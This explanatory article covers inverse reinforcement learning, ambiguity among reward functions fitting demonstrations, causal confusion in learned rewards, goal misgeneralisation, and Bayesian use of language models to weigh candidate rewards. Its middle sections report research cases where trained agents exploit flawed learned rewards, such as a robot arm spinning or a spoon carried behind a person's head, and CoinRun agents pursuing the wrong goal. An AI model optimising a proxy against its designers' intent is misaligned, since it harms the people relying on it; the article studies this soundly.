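# Using language models to select among reward functions inferred from demonstrations

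## Why do many reward functions fit the same demonstrations?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning in which a computer infers what a person wants from demonstrations, which are recordings of someone doing a task or guiding a robot through it. The computer represents what the person wants as a reward function, a rule that scores each situation by how good it is for the person. A robot with a sound reward function can plan for itself, even in rooms where nobody has shown it anything. Engineers use IRL because most real tasks are hard to write down as a rule but fairly easy to demonstrate.

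A few demonstrations almost always fit many reward functions equally well. Some researchers now use large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text, to narrow the choice. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) do this for a robot arm in *Masked IRL*, because they think such models have common-sense knowledge about what matters in a task. How much a language model can add depends on what the demonstrations don't determine about the reward.

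### States, trajectories and features

IRL takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *Bridging Language and Action* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of robots that follow instructions in ordinary language, gives the standard definitions. A state is a description of the world at one moment. An action moves the world from one state to the next, and the environment's dynamics are the rule for those moves, which sometimes involve chance. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards collected along the way, usually with a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay.

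In the experiments of Hwang and colleagues the robot arm carries a coffee mug, and the state is a list of 19 numbers for the positions and rotations of the gripper, a table, a laptop and a person. The sequence of states from start to finish is a trajectory. People rarely care about the raw numbers. They care about features, which are measurable properties such as the distance between the mug and the laptop, and the simplest reward functions are weighted sums of features:

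reward = w₁ × (distance to laptop) + w₂ × (distance to person)

A positive weight means the person wants distance, a negative weight means the person wants closeness, and a zero weight means the feature is irrelevant.

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from behaviour, so it needs an assumption about how the two are related. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which introduced the problem formally, assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal. People don't act optimally all the time, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) replaces that assumption with a probabilistic model of behaviour. A closely related method, maximum causal entropy IRL, was the most popular formulation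 of the problem when Gleave and Toyer wrote their 2022 tutorial, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

### What fitting a reward means

Maximum entropy IRL assumes that a person picks a trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward:

p(trajectory) ∝ exp(total reward)

Dividing this by the sum of the same exponential over every trajectory the person could have taken gives a probability. One extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as probable, so the imagined person usually takes good trajectories, sometimes mediocre ones, and rarely terrible ones. Only differences in reward between trajectories affect these probabilities. Adding 10 to the total reward of every trajectory multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change.

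Fitting means searching for the weights that make the recorded demonstrations most probable. In practice, programs minimise the negative logarithm of that probability, which is equivalent. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the program compares each feature's average in the demonstrations with the average that its current weights predict. It raises the feature's weight if the demonstrated average is higher than the predicted one, lowers it if the demonstrated average is lower, and stops when the two agree for every feature. A real robot has too many possible trajectories to sum over, so Hwang and colleagues estimate the sum from a sample.

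Suppose a robot carries a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person, both on the same side of its route, and has only two possible paths. The straight path keeps a distance of 1 from each, and the curved path keeps a distance of 3 from each. The person guiding the robot chooses the curved path.

If this person cares only about the laptop, the weights are (1, 0). The straight path then earns a reward of 1 and the curve earns 3, so the probability of the curve is e³ / (e³ + e¹), or 0.88. If the person cares only about people, the weights are (0, 1), and the rewards and the probability are the same. Weights of (0.5, 0.5) also give 0.88. The curve's reward minus the straight path's is always 2 × (w₁ + w₂), so all pairs of weights that add up to 1 fit equally well. One such pair is (2, −1), which rewards the robot for protecting the laptop and moving towards the person.

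Repetition does not help. If the person made a hundred trips and took the curve on 88 of them, the average distance would be about 2.76 from the laptop and 2.76 from the person, and any weights adding up to 1 would reproduce both figures. The fit pins down the sum of the weights and has nothing to say about the split. (With a single trip even the sum is loose, since the fit can always push the probability of the curve closer to 1 by making the weights larger. The example holds the sum at 1 to keep the comparison fair.)

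### Rewards that better data cannot rule out

The cup example is ambiguous because the two distances rise and fall together in that scene. Other ambiguities remain even in a scene with more variation. The simplest comes from a reward function that gives every state the same number. Every behaviour then earns the same reward, so every behaviour is optimal, including whatever the person did. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that earlier papers often used this case to show that the problem has no unique answer, and lists Ng and Russell's among the papers that raised the concern.

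Ng and Russell called this general problem degeneracy. They worked out the full set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, found that it was large, and suggested choosing the one that best distinguishes the observed policy from worse ones. The maximum entropy assumption provides another way to rule out the constant reward. Under this assumption, a constant reward makes the straight path and the curve equally probable, so the demonstrated curve has a probability of 0.5, compared with 0.88 under the other candidates.

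Reward shaping is harder to get rid of. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, credit the idea to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. Attach any number Φ to each state, with 0 for states where the task ends, and change the reward for each step as follows:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

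Suppose there is no discounting and Φ is 5 in a doorway and 0 elsewhere. The robot then gains 5 on entering the doorway and loses 5 on leaving it. Over a trajectory, these gains and losses cancel, apart from a term that depends only on the starting state. The total reward of every trajectory from a given start therefore changes by the same amount, which leaves their ranking and maximum entropy probabilities unchanged. Demonstrations in that environment can't be used to distinguish the new reward function from the old one, even if the two look completely different.

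Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which reward functions remain possible when a learner has unlimited data and the demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy rule. These reward functions can differ by shaping and by how they distribute reward among the states that an action might lead to, provided that the action's expected reward stays the same. If the learner sees only trajectories, they can also differ in states that nobody can reach. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends a result of this kind to much more general state and action spaces. It shows that, with a fixed start and fixed dynamics, demonstrations determine the reward up to shaping and changes in regions that the expert never visits.

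### The set of everything that fits

Since no single answer exists, a number of researchers have stopped looking for one and study the whole collection of compatible rewards, which they call the feasible reward set. The treatment by Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, is a current one. They describe a behaviour by its occupancy, meaning the discounted share of time it spends on each pair of state and action. The return of a behaviour is then, up to a constant factor, the reward of each pair times its share, added up. A reward function belongs to the feasible set if no achievable behaviour earns more under it than the demonstrated one:

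r · d(demonstrated) ≥ r · d(alternative), for every achievable alternative

Each alternative adds one inequality, which rules out the rewards under which that alternative would have been the better choice. A constant reward satisfies every inequality with equality, so none of them rules it out. Kim and colleagues point out that a standard solver may well return a constant reward, depending on how it breaks ties.

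Kim and colleagues mainly study people who demonstrate imperfectly. Each demonstrator has a stated limit on how far from optimal they may be, and the feasible set contains the rewards that respect every limit. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set. Kim and colleagues prove that it shrinks the set when the new demonstrator spends enough time, relative to their own limit, on states and actions that no earlier demonstrator visited.

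They tested the idea in a simulated 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short of optimal under the recovered reward. The average shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty, while a maximum entropy fit to the same pooled data improved only from 0.564 to 0.550. This is a toy world, and the method was given limits on each demonstrator's error, which a robot in a kitchen would lack. Still, coverage also matters in the cup example, because a hundred more trips past the same laptop and the same person would cover no new situations.

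### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

A large feasible set need not matter. Skalse and colleagues propose that the ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards that the data cannot separate lead to the same result in the intended use. Much of IRL passes this test, as long as the robot stays in the environment where it learned. Skalse's Oxford thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), shows that a reward learned from a true maximum causal entropy demonstrator ranks all policies in that environment just as the real reward does. He adds that actual people do not fit the model so neatly.

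Ambiguity does harm when the candidate reward functions favour different behaviour in a new setting. In one of Skalse's examples, a robot on a slippery grid may slide diagonally when it tries to go right. One reward function simply rewards moving right, while another gives a large reward for one of the diagonal slides and a small penalty for landing directly to the right. Going right has the highest expected reward under both functions. On a dry floor, the robot never slides, so the second function only penalizes going right, and a robot maximizing it goes left.

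Even shaping can be harmful, because it cancels only if the robot discounts the future at the same rate as the demonstrator, as Skalse also shows. Suppose the demonstrator's discount factor γ is 0.9, and a shaped reward adds 9 for stepping into a side room and subtracts 10 on the next step. The demonstrator values the two changes together at 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. A robot with a γ of 0.5 values them at 9 − 0.5 × 10 = 4, so it may take a detour into the side room.

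Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the dynamics of a new environment differ from those of the old one, a reward that fits the old environment perfectly can have any expected value in the new one. The proof requires rewards that depend on the state an action leads to, and the result is weaker for simpler kinds of reward. It means that successful transfer can't be guaranteed, but it doesn't show that transfer usually fails.

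The cup example fails for a more ordinary reason. Its rewards are simple and its dynamics never change. Suppose the laptop and the person are on opposite sides of the route. Path A keeps a distance of 3 from the laptop and 1 from the person, and path B reverses these distances.

| Weights (laptop, person) | Probability of the curve in the old scene | Reward of A in the new scene | Reward of B in the new scene | Better path |
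|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.88 | 3 | 1 | A |
| (0, 1) | 0.88 | 1 | 3 | B |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.88 | 2 | 2 | neither |

Three rewards that fit the demonstration equally well now give three different recommendations. If the person cares only about the laptop and the robot has settled on (0, 1), it takes path B and earns 1 under the person's reward when it could have earned 3. The difference of 2 is its regret. In the old scene, the robot was never near one object and far from the other, so the demonstration gives no information about how to trade them off. Skalse and colleagues remark that when two environments have very different reachable states, the learned reward in the new one depends mostly on the learning algorithm's biases.

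### Choosing without outside information

When no more information is available, a robot must still act, and there are rules for choosing from the feasible set. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts existing methods into three families. Best-case methods use any reward that fits, in the hope that it is the right one, and in experiments they have often generalised badly. Worst-case methods choose the behaviour that minimises the largest possible regret. Average-case methods weight each compatible reward and minimise the expected regret.

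None of these methods reliably gets the cup past the laptop. If the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, a best-case method returns A or B depending on which candidate reward it found. A worst-case method tosses a coin between A and B, because either one could lose 2, while the coin toss loses at most 1 on average whichever reward is true. An average-case method with equal weights plans with the mean reward, (0.5, 0.5), and is indifferent between A and B. Ng and Russell's heuristic does no better, nor does the related rule in Kim and colleagues, which favours the reward with the widest gap between the demonstrators and some poor baseline. With the straight path as the baseline, that gap is 2 for every candidate.

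Lazzati and Metelli show that equal weights are not always neutral. Spreading weight evenly over all rewards between −1 and 1, a popular choice, makes some policies more probable than others before any demonstration. They construct weightings without this bias, and their method then plans with the average of the compatible rewards. That is a sensible default for a robot that has no other information. In the cup example, though, the evidence is exactly symmetrical between the laptop and the person, so an unbiased rule cannot favour either one.

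Breaking the tie requires information from outside the demonstration, such as another demonstration in a better-chosen scene. If the person steers the robot along path A when the laptop and the person are on opposite sides, the weights (1, 0) give that choice a probability of 0.88 and the weights (0, 1) give it 0.12. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) builds on earlier proofs that rewards transfer once experts have demonstrated under sufficiently different dynamics. Because expert demonstrations are hard to obtain, its method first cycles through the available dynamics to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then chooses the dynamics for further demonstrations to reduce the remaining uncertainty.

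Somebody must still set up those scenes and perform the demonstrations, and a home robot's owner may not have the patience. Hwang and colleagues motivate their work with an example similar to the cup: one demonstration near a laptop and a person could mean that the robot should avoid the laptop, stay close to the person, do both, or simply move in curves. A spoken instruction to stay away from the laptop would resolve the ambiguity with almost no effort. General knowledge that a language model learns from text, such as the fact that spilled coffee ruins laptops and scalds people, is also relevant but less decisive.

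## Why do rewards learned from little data depend on the wrong details?

The reward in the cup example was a weighted sum of two features. Many real systems give the learner dozens of inputs and a neural network, a model that can combine them in almost any way. Many more reward functions then fit the same examples, and many of them rely on details the person never cared about.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) describes a person who wants a robot arm to pick up a box big enough to store toys. In every training example the large box is red and the small box is blue, so a model that rewards redness fits the examples perfectly. Given a large blue box and a small red one, it may choose the small one. The link between redness and good behaviour is a spurious correlation, one that holds in the training data but fails elsewhere.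 Researchers call it causal confusion when a model treats something that merely accompanies good behaviour as the reason for it.

Suppose a robot is trained to prefer a large red box to a small blue one, and its reward is a × size + b × redness, where large and red count as 1 and small and blue count as 0. The large red box beats the small blue one by a + b, so training increases a + b. If both weights start at zero, they grow at the same rate because the two inputs are identical in every example. If the colours are then swapped, the large blue box beats the small red one by a − b, which is zero, so the reward doesn't favour either box. Now suppose the camera gives red a value of 3 instead of 1. Training increases b three times as fast as a, and redness ends up contributing nine times as much to the reward as size does. After the swap, the small red box gets a much higher reward than the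 large blue one, so the robot picks it.

Small data sets add accidental correlations to systematic ones like this. If an irrelevant input is equally likely to be higher or lower in the better of two trajectories, there is a 1 in 16 chance that it will be always higher or always lower in the better one across five comparisons. A robot with 100 independent inputs of this kind would have about six that match all five comparisons by chance. With twenty comparisons, it would almost certainly have none. More data therefore removes the accidental correlations, but the correlation with colour remains if the large box is red in every scene.

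### High test scores and bad behaviour

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, warned that learned rewards could go wrong in this way. In their example, a program learning to drive comes to reward braking when the brake indicator on the dashboard is on. The first systematic study followed two years later, when Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, examined rewards learned from comparisons. In this method a person sees two trajectories, A and B, and says which is better. The model assumes that

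p(B preferred to A) = exp(reward of B) / (exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B))

and training fits the reward function to the recorded answers.

Tien and colleagues used three simulated tasks and no human participants. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm. For each task, they trained an expert policy and mixed in random actions at various rates to produce trajectories of varying quality. They then used the true reward function to label every possible pair of trajectories, which gave 52,326 comparisons from 324 trajectories. They trained a neural network to learn a reward from these labels, then used reinforcement learning to train a new policy on that reward.

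The network's inputs included everything needed to calculate the true reward, along with distractors, which are inputs irrelevant to it. The distractors were ordinary readings of the robot's state. In Reacher, 8 of the 13 inputs were distractors, including the angles and speeds of the joints.

| Task | Held-out comparisons ranked correctly | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
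|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor training of the policies doesn't explain these failures. In Reacher, the learned reward gave the bad policy an average score of 45.0 and the good one 3.4, so the bad policy was better at what the learned reward measured. Tien and colleagues use the term "reward misidentification" for cases where a learned reward has a low test error but leads to bad behaviour once a policy optimises it.

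In the Reacher training data, states with fast-moving joints had slightly higher rewards, and the network learned a small bonus for speed. The held-out trajectories came from the same source, so their speeds were similar and the bonus rarely changed their ranking. Reinforcement learning, however, maximizes the learned reward, and the bonus became huge when the arm spun faster than anything in the data. The robot therefore learned to fold its arm and spin.

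In the feeding task, the network learned the wrong rule from a relevant input, the spoon's position minus the mouth's position. This difference is negative on one side of the mouth and positive on the other. In most training trajectories, the spoon approached from the front, so moving it further back also brought it closer to the mouth. The network learned to reward moving the spoon back, even past the mouth, so the robot carried it behind the person's head.

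More comparisons of the same kind helped some tasks much more than others. Increasing the number from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 5.7% to 60.3% in Feeding, but only from 4.0% to 10.0% in Reacher and from zero to 1.3% in Itch Scratching. Another task used a simulated runner whose reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, and there the learned reward roughly matched the true one with 7,140 comparisons. Errors in the stated preferences worsened the results. Validation accuracy was a poor guide to behaviour, as some models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5%.

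### From comparisons to demonstrations

These results come from comparisons, whereas inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations. The lesson also applies to demonstrations because the formula above is the maximum entropy rule with only two trajectories to choose from. In both cases, the learned reward can depend on an input that always rises with the real cause instead of on the cause itself.

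*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) describes the same fault in IRL itself. Expert demonstrations are scarce, so engineers often pool demonstrations from several people and label them all as good. If most of them come from someone who likes to keep to the left-hand wall, the learned reward will be higher for keeping to that wall.

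The parallel isn't exact, because IRL compares the demonstrations with other things the robot could have done. A strange behaviour such as spinning can therefore count against a reward if it is among those alternatives. This protects against some of what happened in Reacher, but it doesn't help when the wanted and unwanted features change together in every trajectory the scene allows, as they did for the cup.

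### Later tests of the same fault

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, studied the offline case, in which the learner has a fixed collection of trajectories and can't try anything new while learning the reward. They call the fault reward confusion and built six small grid-world tasks to provoke it. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. Good trajectories stop at the goal, so still water predicts success, but the water also settles if the agent stops anywhere else. In the other three, the goal is usually in one place, or the key to pick up is usually yellow, and these patterns change at test time.

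Their remedy, IMPEC, keeps a probability distribution over the reward network's weights to measure the network's uncertainty. It picks the trajectory whose rank would reduce this uncertainty most, requests comparisons with a few trajectories already in a sorted list, and inserts the new one in its place. Each insertion yields more comparisons without further questions, because a trajectory that ranks above trajectory B also ranks above everything below B.

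With equal numbers of questions, IMPEC had the highest average return on five of the six tasks. On a task that included a strip of lava, it averaged 17.65, compared with 8.70 for ordinary preference learning. The evidence is thin because each result rests on five runs, and the advantage over ordinary learning was statistically significant at the 5% level on only one task. In a separate test with 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed twice and ordinary learning failed six times. Ordinary learning needed about ten times as much comparison data to become as consistent. The sorted list makes IMPEC sensitive to mistakes, since one wrong answer can misplace a trajectory and corrupt every comparison derived from it.

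Newer methods still have this problem. In 2026 Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested the box example with simulated cubes, training on one colour scheme and then swapping the colours. In a picking task, a standard reward model given the positions and colours as numbers ranked 98.0% of pairs correctly with the original colours and 54.0% after the swap. With camera images as input, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 16.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The drop varied by task. In a pushing task with numerical inputs, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98.7%. Increasing the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task barely helped the baseline methods. In a version trained on two tasks together, adding the stated reason that "the cube is larger" raised accuracy on the swapped picking task from 60.0% to 82.0%.

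### The coin at the end of the level

A related failure can occur even when the reward is correct. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game designed to test how well trained agents cope with new levels. The agent starts at the far left, the coin lies at the far right, and the only reward is for collecting the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents in this setting and then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

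Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. Every reward in training was accurate, but "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour on every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn. An agent running right still bumps into many displaced coins, so counting coins can hide the failure. *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, reports that the trained agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, and suggests that the trained agent may just have been better at avoiding monsters and lava.

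Here too, the learning algorithm's biases determine what the training data leave open. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) note in *Goal Misgeneralization* that random effects, such as the network's starting values, also affect the result.

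A robot that learns from people can therefore face this ambiguity twice, first when it infers a reward from examples and again when it trains a policy on that reward. Choosing better among rewards fixes only the first problem. A robot avoids the second if it uses its reward to score possible trajectories directly instead of training a policy.

### What varied data can do

The obvious remedy is to include examples in which the wanted and unwanted details don't occur together. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour.

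That figure varies by task. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained agents on three maze tasks and varied the share of levels that separated the true goal from a false one. Ordinary training failed until this share reached about 10% in two tasks and 1% in the third. They also explain why a small share may not be enough. If the best possible return on a level is at most 1 and 1% of levels separate the goals, an agent that pursues the false goal everywhere loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum can therefore produce that agent.

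Their alternative uses a program to find levels where the agent's regret is high, then trains the agent on them. In a maze where the cheese is usually in the corner, every version they tried learned to reach the cheese when only 1% of levels distinguished that goal from reaching the corner. But the method depends on good estimates of regret, and in the most complex maze one version did worse than ordinary training because its estimates were poor. It also needs a simulator that can produce levels distinguishing the two goals and a reliable reward on those levels, which a robot still inferring the reward from demonstrations does not have.

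Ovinnikov and colleagues make more use of variation already in the data. They split the demonstrations into groups, for instance by expert, and penalise reward functions that depend on correlations found in only some groups. In the example of the left-hand wall, a second expert who keeps to the right would reveal that keeping to the left is only a habit. The engineer has to know who gave each demonstration, and the method doesn't filter out a detail that all the experts share, such as the laptop and the person being on the same side.

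### Choosing the inputs by hand

An engineer can also remove the misleading inputs, or distractors. When Tien and colleagues removed them from Reacher, performance improved drastically, and it worsened almost in proportion to the number of distractors they left in. In Itch Scratching, removing distractors wasn't enough, because the true reward depended on a complicated combination of contact, movement and force. Performance rose sharply only after they added a ready-made input that recorded whether the robot had scratched successfully.

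Removing distractors requires someone to know in advance which inputs matter for each task, and leaving out a relevant input can be worse than leaving in an irrelevant one. In Feeding, a model given all the relevant inputs led to a 97.3% success rate. Without information about the food, the success rate was 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. Removing distractors also did not fix the case where the spoon went behind the head, because the spoon's position relative to the mouth was a relevant input, so it was kept.

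### Keeping several candidates and asking

A more cautious robot keeps several reward functions that fit the demonstrations and checks whether they lead to the same action. Rewards for size and for redness do so when the robot faces a large red box and a small blue one, so it can go ahead. If the large box is blue and the small one is red, the two rewards lead to different actions, and the robot can stop and ask a person.

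This works only if the candidates include the right reward. Networks trained on the same data may all learn the same shortcut, in which case they agree on the wrong box and the robot never asks. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, two existing methods that used uncertainty to choose individual comparisons often did no better than ordinary learning. Tien and colleagues repeatedly collected new trajectories from the current policy, labelled them and retrained, but after 50 rounds the learned reward still led to poor behaviour.

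Asking about features may be more efficient. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a person who shows a robot how to carry coffee while concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The cup passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy to notice it, and the demonstrations fit both explanations. Their robot looks for features that vary more than they would if the person were controlling them, says which one it is unsure about, and asks for new demonstrations with that feature in mind.

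In simulations that began with ten demonstrations and added up to five more, these targeted requests generally recovered the reward faster than requests about random features. Merker and colleagues also ran a study with 12 people and a real robot arm. On a scale where the best trajectory scores 1 and the worst 0, new demonstrations raised the score by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. They lowered it by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it only showed what it had learned so far. The effect was statistically clear but small, and the robot always named the correct feature, so the study didn't test whether it could find the gap in real people's demonstrations.

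In this study, the person had to spend time giving three extra demonstrations per task. The robot also needs a list of features to ask about, and if the list is long, it asks pointless questions about irrelevant objects such as forks and apples. To shorten the list, Merker and colleagues gave a language model a description of the task and asked which features a typical person would consider necessary.

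## How can a language model weigh one candidate reward against another?

A language model can give each candidate reward a probability, which the robot then revises as the person says or does more. The standard formula for such revisions is Bayes' rule. For a robot that has seen some demonstrations and heard some words, it is

p(reward | demonstrations, words) ∝ p(demonstrations | reward) × p(words | reward) × p(reward)

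The last term is the prior, the probability of a candidate before any evidence. The other two terms on the right are likelihoods, the probabilities that a person with this reward would have moved that way and said those words. The robot multiplies the three numbers for each candidate, then scales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior.

Roboticists used this rule before they had language models. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that starts with a prior over feature weights, multiplies it by the likelihood of each demonstration, and then shows the person several trajectories and asks which one they like best. The likelihood is the maximum entropy rule with one extra number, β (beta), which multiplies the reward inside the exponential. If β is 0, the person moves at random and the demonstrations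 carry no information, while a larger β means a more reliable demonstrator. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a robot gains the most information by collecting demonstrations first and asking questions afterwards.

A language model can supply the prior from its general knowledge. It can also interpret a person's words by estimating how likely someone with each reward would be to say them. Finally, it can write the list of candidates, since Bayes' rule only compares rewards that have already been proposed.

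These jobs are easy to mix up. If an engineer asks the model which reward a speaker probably has, the answer already combines the speaker's words with the model's general knowledge. Suppose the model gives one candidate a probability of 0.90 and two others 0.05 each. Multiplying these by a separate prior of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 from the same model and renormalizing raises the 0.90 to 0.96 without any new evidence, because the general knowledge is counted twice.

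### The cup example with a language model's weights

In the original cup scene, the demonstrated curve has a probability of 0.88 whether the person cares only about the laptop, only about people, or equally about both. The person then says "stay away from my laptop", and a language model turns this into weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 for these three possibilities. Multiplying each weight by 0.88 and rescaling gives the same weights, so the language model's output alone determines the result.

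That is fine if the language model is right, but suppose it misjudges the person and gives 0.05 to the laptop reward, 0.90 to the person reward and 0.05 to the mixed one. The robot can discover the mistake in the scene with the laptop and the person on opposite sides, where the person guides the cup along path A, far from the laptop. This choice has a probability of 0.88 under the laptop reward, 0.12 under the person reward and 0.50 under the mixed one.

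| Evidence | Laptop only | Person only | Both | Path with the higher expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken prior | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | B |
| One demonstration of path A | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.14 | B |
| Two demonstrations of path A | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.20 | A |

After one demonstration, the robot would still take the wrong path if it acted on its own. Each demonstration of path A multiplies the odds of the laptop reward against the person reward by e², or about 7.4. The mistaken prior set these odds at 1 to 18, so two demonstrations make the laptop reward more likely than the person reward. If the prior had been 0.001 for the laptop and 0.998 for the person, the robot would have needed four demonstrations.

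These figures assume that β is 1. If β is 2, one demonstration puts the laptop reward ahead, and if β is 0.5, it takes three. The number of demonstrations a person needs to override the language model therefore depends on β, which the engineer has to choose.

If the language model gives a candidate a probability of zero, no demonstration can raise that probability, because zero times anything is zero. Leaving a candidate off the list has the same effect. Engineers who use a language model to mask irrelevant inputs face a similar choice between giving a detail less weight and removing it.

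Exclusion has advantages. One of the odd rewards that fitted the original demonstration had weights of (2, −1), which send the robot towards the person. Path A has a probability of over 0.99 under this reward, compared with 0.88 under the laptop reward, so demonstrations of path A slightly favour the odd reward, and only the prior counts against it. Excluding it is simple and probably safe, but giving it a very low probability has nearly the same effect and leaves room for correction.

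That room matters because language models make mistakes. *Using large language models to suggest informative prior distributions in Bayesian regression*, a statistics article, notes that language models have absorbed much useful knowledge but may produce inconsistent, biased or false statements. It considers relying on them alone risky.

### Inferring a reward from what a speaker chose to say

The weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 treat "stay away from my laptop" as a description of what the person cares about, but the person might only have been pointing out the curved path. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) built a model that allows for both possibilities in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*. In their example, a customer asks for "the JetBlue flight", which is expensive. The choice of flight suggests that the customer likes both JetBlue and high prices. The wording suggests that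 the airline matters more, and the customer may still prefer cheap flights when other things are equal.

Their formula mixes the two uses of language:

p(words | reward) = α × p(words pointing to the best option) + (1 − α) × p(words describing the reward)

For the first part, the program finds the best flight under a candidate reward and works out how well the words distinguish it from the other flights on offer. The second part estimates how likely a person with that reward would be to describe the reward in those words, regardless of the flights on offer. The number α (alpha) sets the balance between the two parts, and Lin and colleagues used 0.5. They built both parts on BERT, an early language model, which they trained further on their own data.

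The formula makes the robot with the cup more cautious. Suppose people describing their preferences would say "stay away from my laptop" 18% of the time if they care only about the laptop, and 1% of the time otherwise. With equal priors, this gives the weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Now suppose that people who only want to point out the curve would use the same words 10% of the time, whatever their reward. With α at 0.5, the likelihoods become 0.14, 0.055 and 0.055, and the weights become 0.56, 0.22 and 0.22. With α at 1, the words don't distinguish the candidates, because the curve is the best path under all of them.

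To test the model, Lin and colleagues paired online workers for a flight-booking game. One worker played the customer and received a hidden reward function with weights for eight features, such as airline and price. The other played the assistant. In the first round, the customer described the best of three flights. In each later round, the assistant saw three new flights and could pick one or ask for another description. Correct picks earned points and wrong ones incurred penalties. Customers therefore had a reason to say things that would still be useful in later rounds. The workers played 813 games and produced 2,568 utterances.

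The program took the assistant's place and updated its probabilities after each utterance. Lin and colleagues then generated 1,000 random sets of three flights and checked how often the inferred and true rewards were highest for the same flight. This happened 59.1% of the time with the full model, 57.8% with a version that treated words only as descriptions of the reward, and 52.8% with one that treated them only as pointers to a flight. Guessing would score about 33%. A program given the exact weights of three random features and no information about the other five scored 60.2%.

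The advantage over the description-only version was statistically significant but small. Descriptions helped most in the early rounds, since people tend to mention the features they feel most strongly about. They then keep mentioning the same features, while each new choice of flight gives information about all eight. Always choosing the better of the two readings for each utterance would have scored 62.9%, so there was some room for improvement.

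Lin and colleagues evaluated the program on the 91 games in which the two players had communicated best, which made the test easier. The researchers had also given the customers random preferences to act out, so general knowledge about what travellers want would not have helped. The program therefore started with equal probabilities for all rewards. Lin and colleagues suggest adding a more natural prior, for example that people tend to prefer cheaper flights. They also note that customers could click on the flight they want, which would give the program a demonstration as well as words.

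### Leaving the whole calculation to the language model

A simpler design would show a language model everything the person has done and ask what the person wants. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with a version of the flight task that had four features and 624 possible reward functions. In each of five rounds, the language model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the simulated customer wanted, without being given a description of the customer's preferences. With so few possible reward functions, an ordinary program could apply Bayes' rule exactly, which gave a standard to compare the language model against.

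The exact program picked the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Eight language models scored between 37% and 58% after five rounds, and most had barely improved since the first. Neither asking them to reason step by step nor giving them 30 rounds instead of five meaningfully improved their scores. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and Qiu and colleagues left open whether newer ones trained to reason at length would do better.

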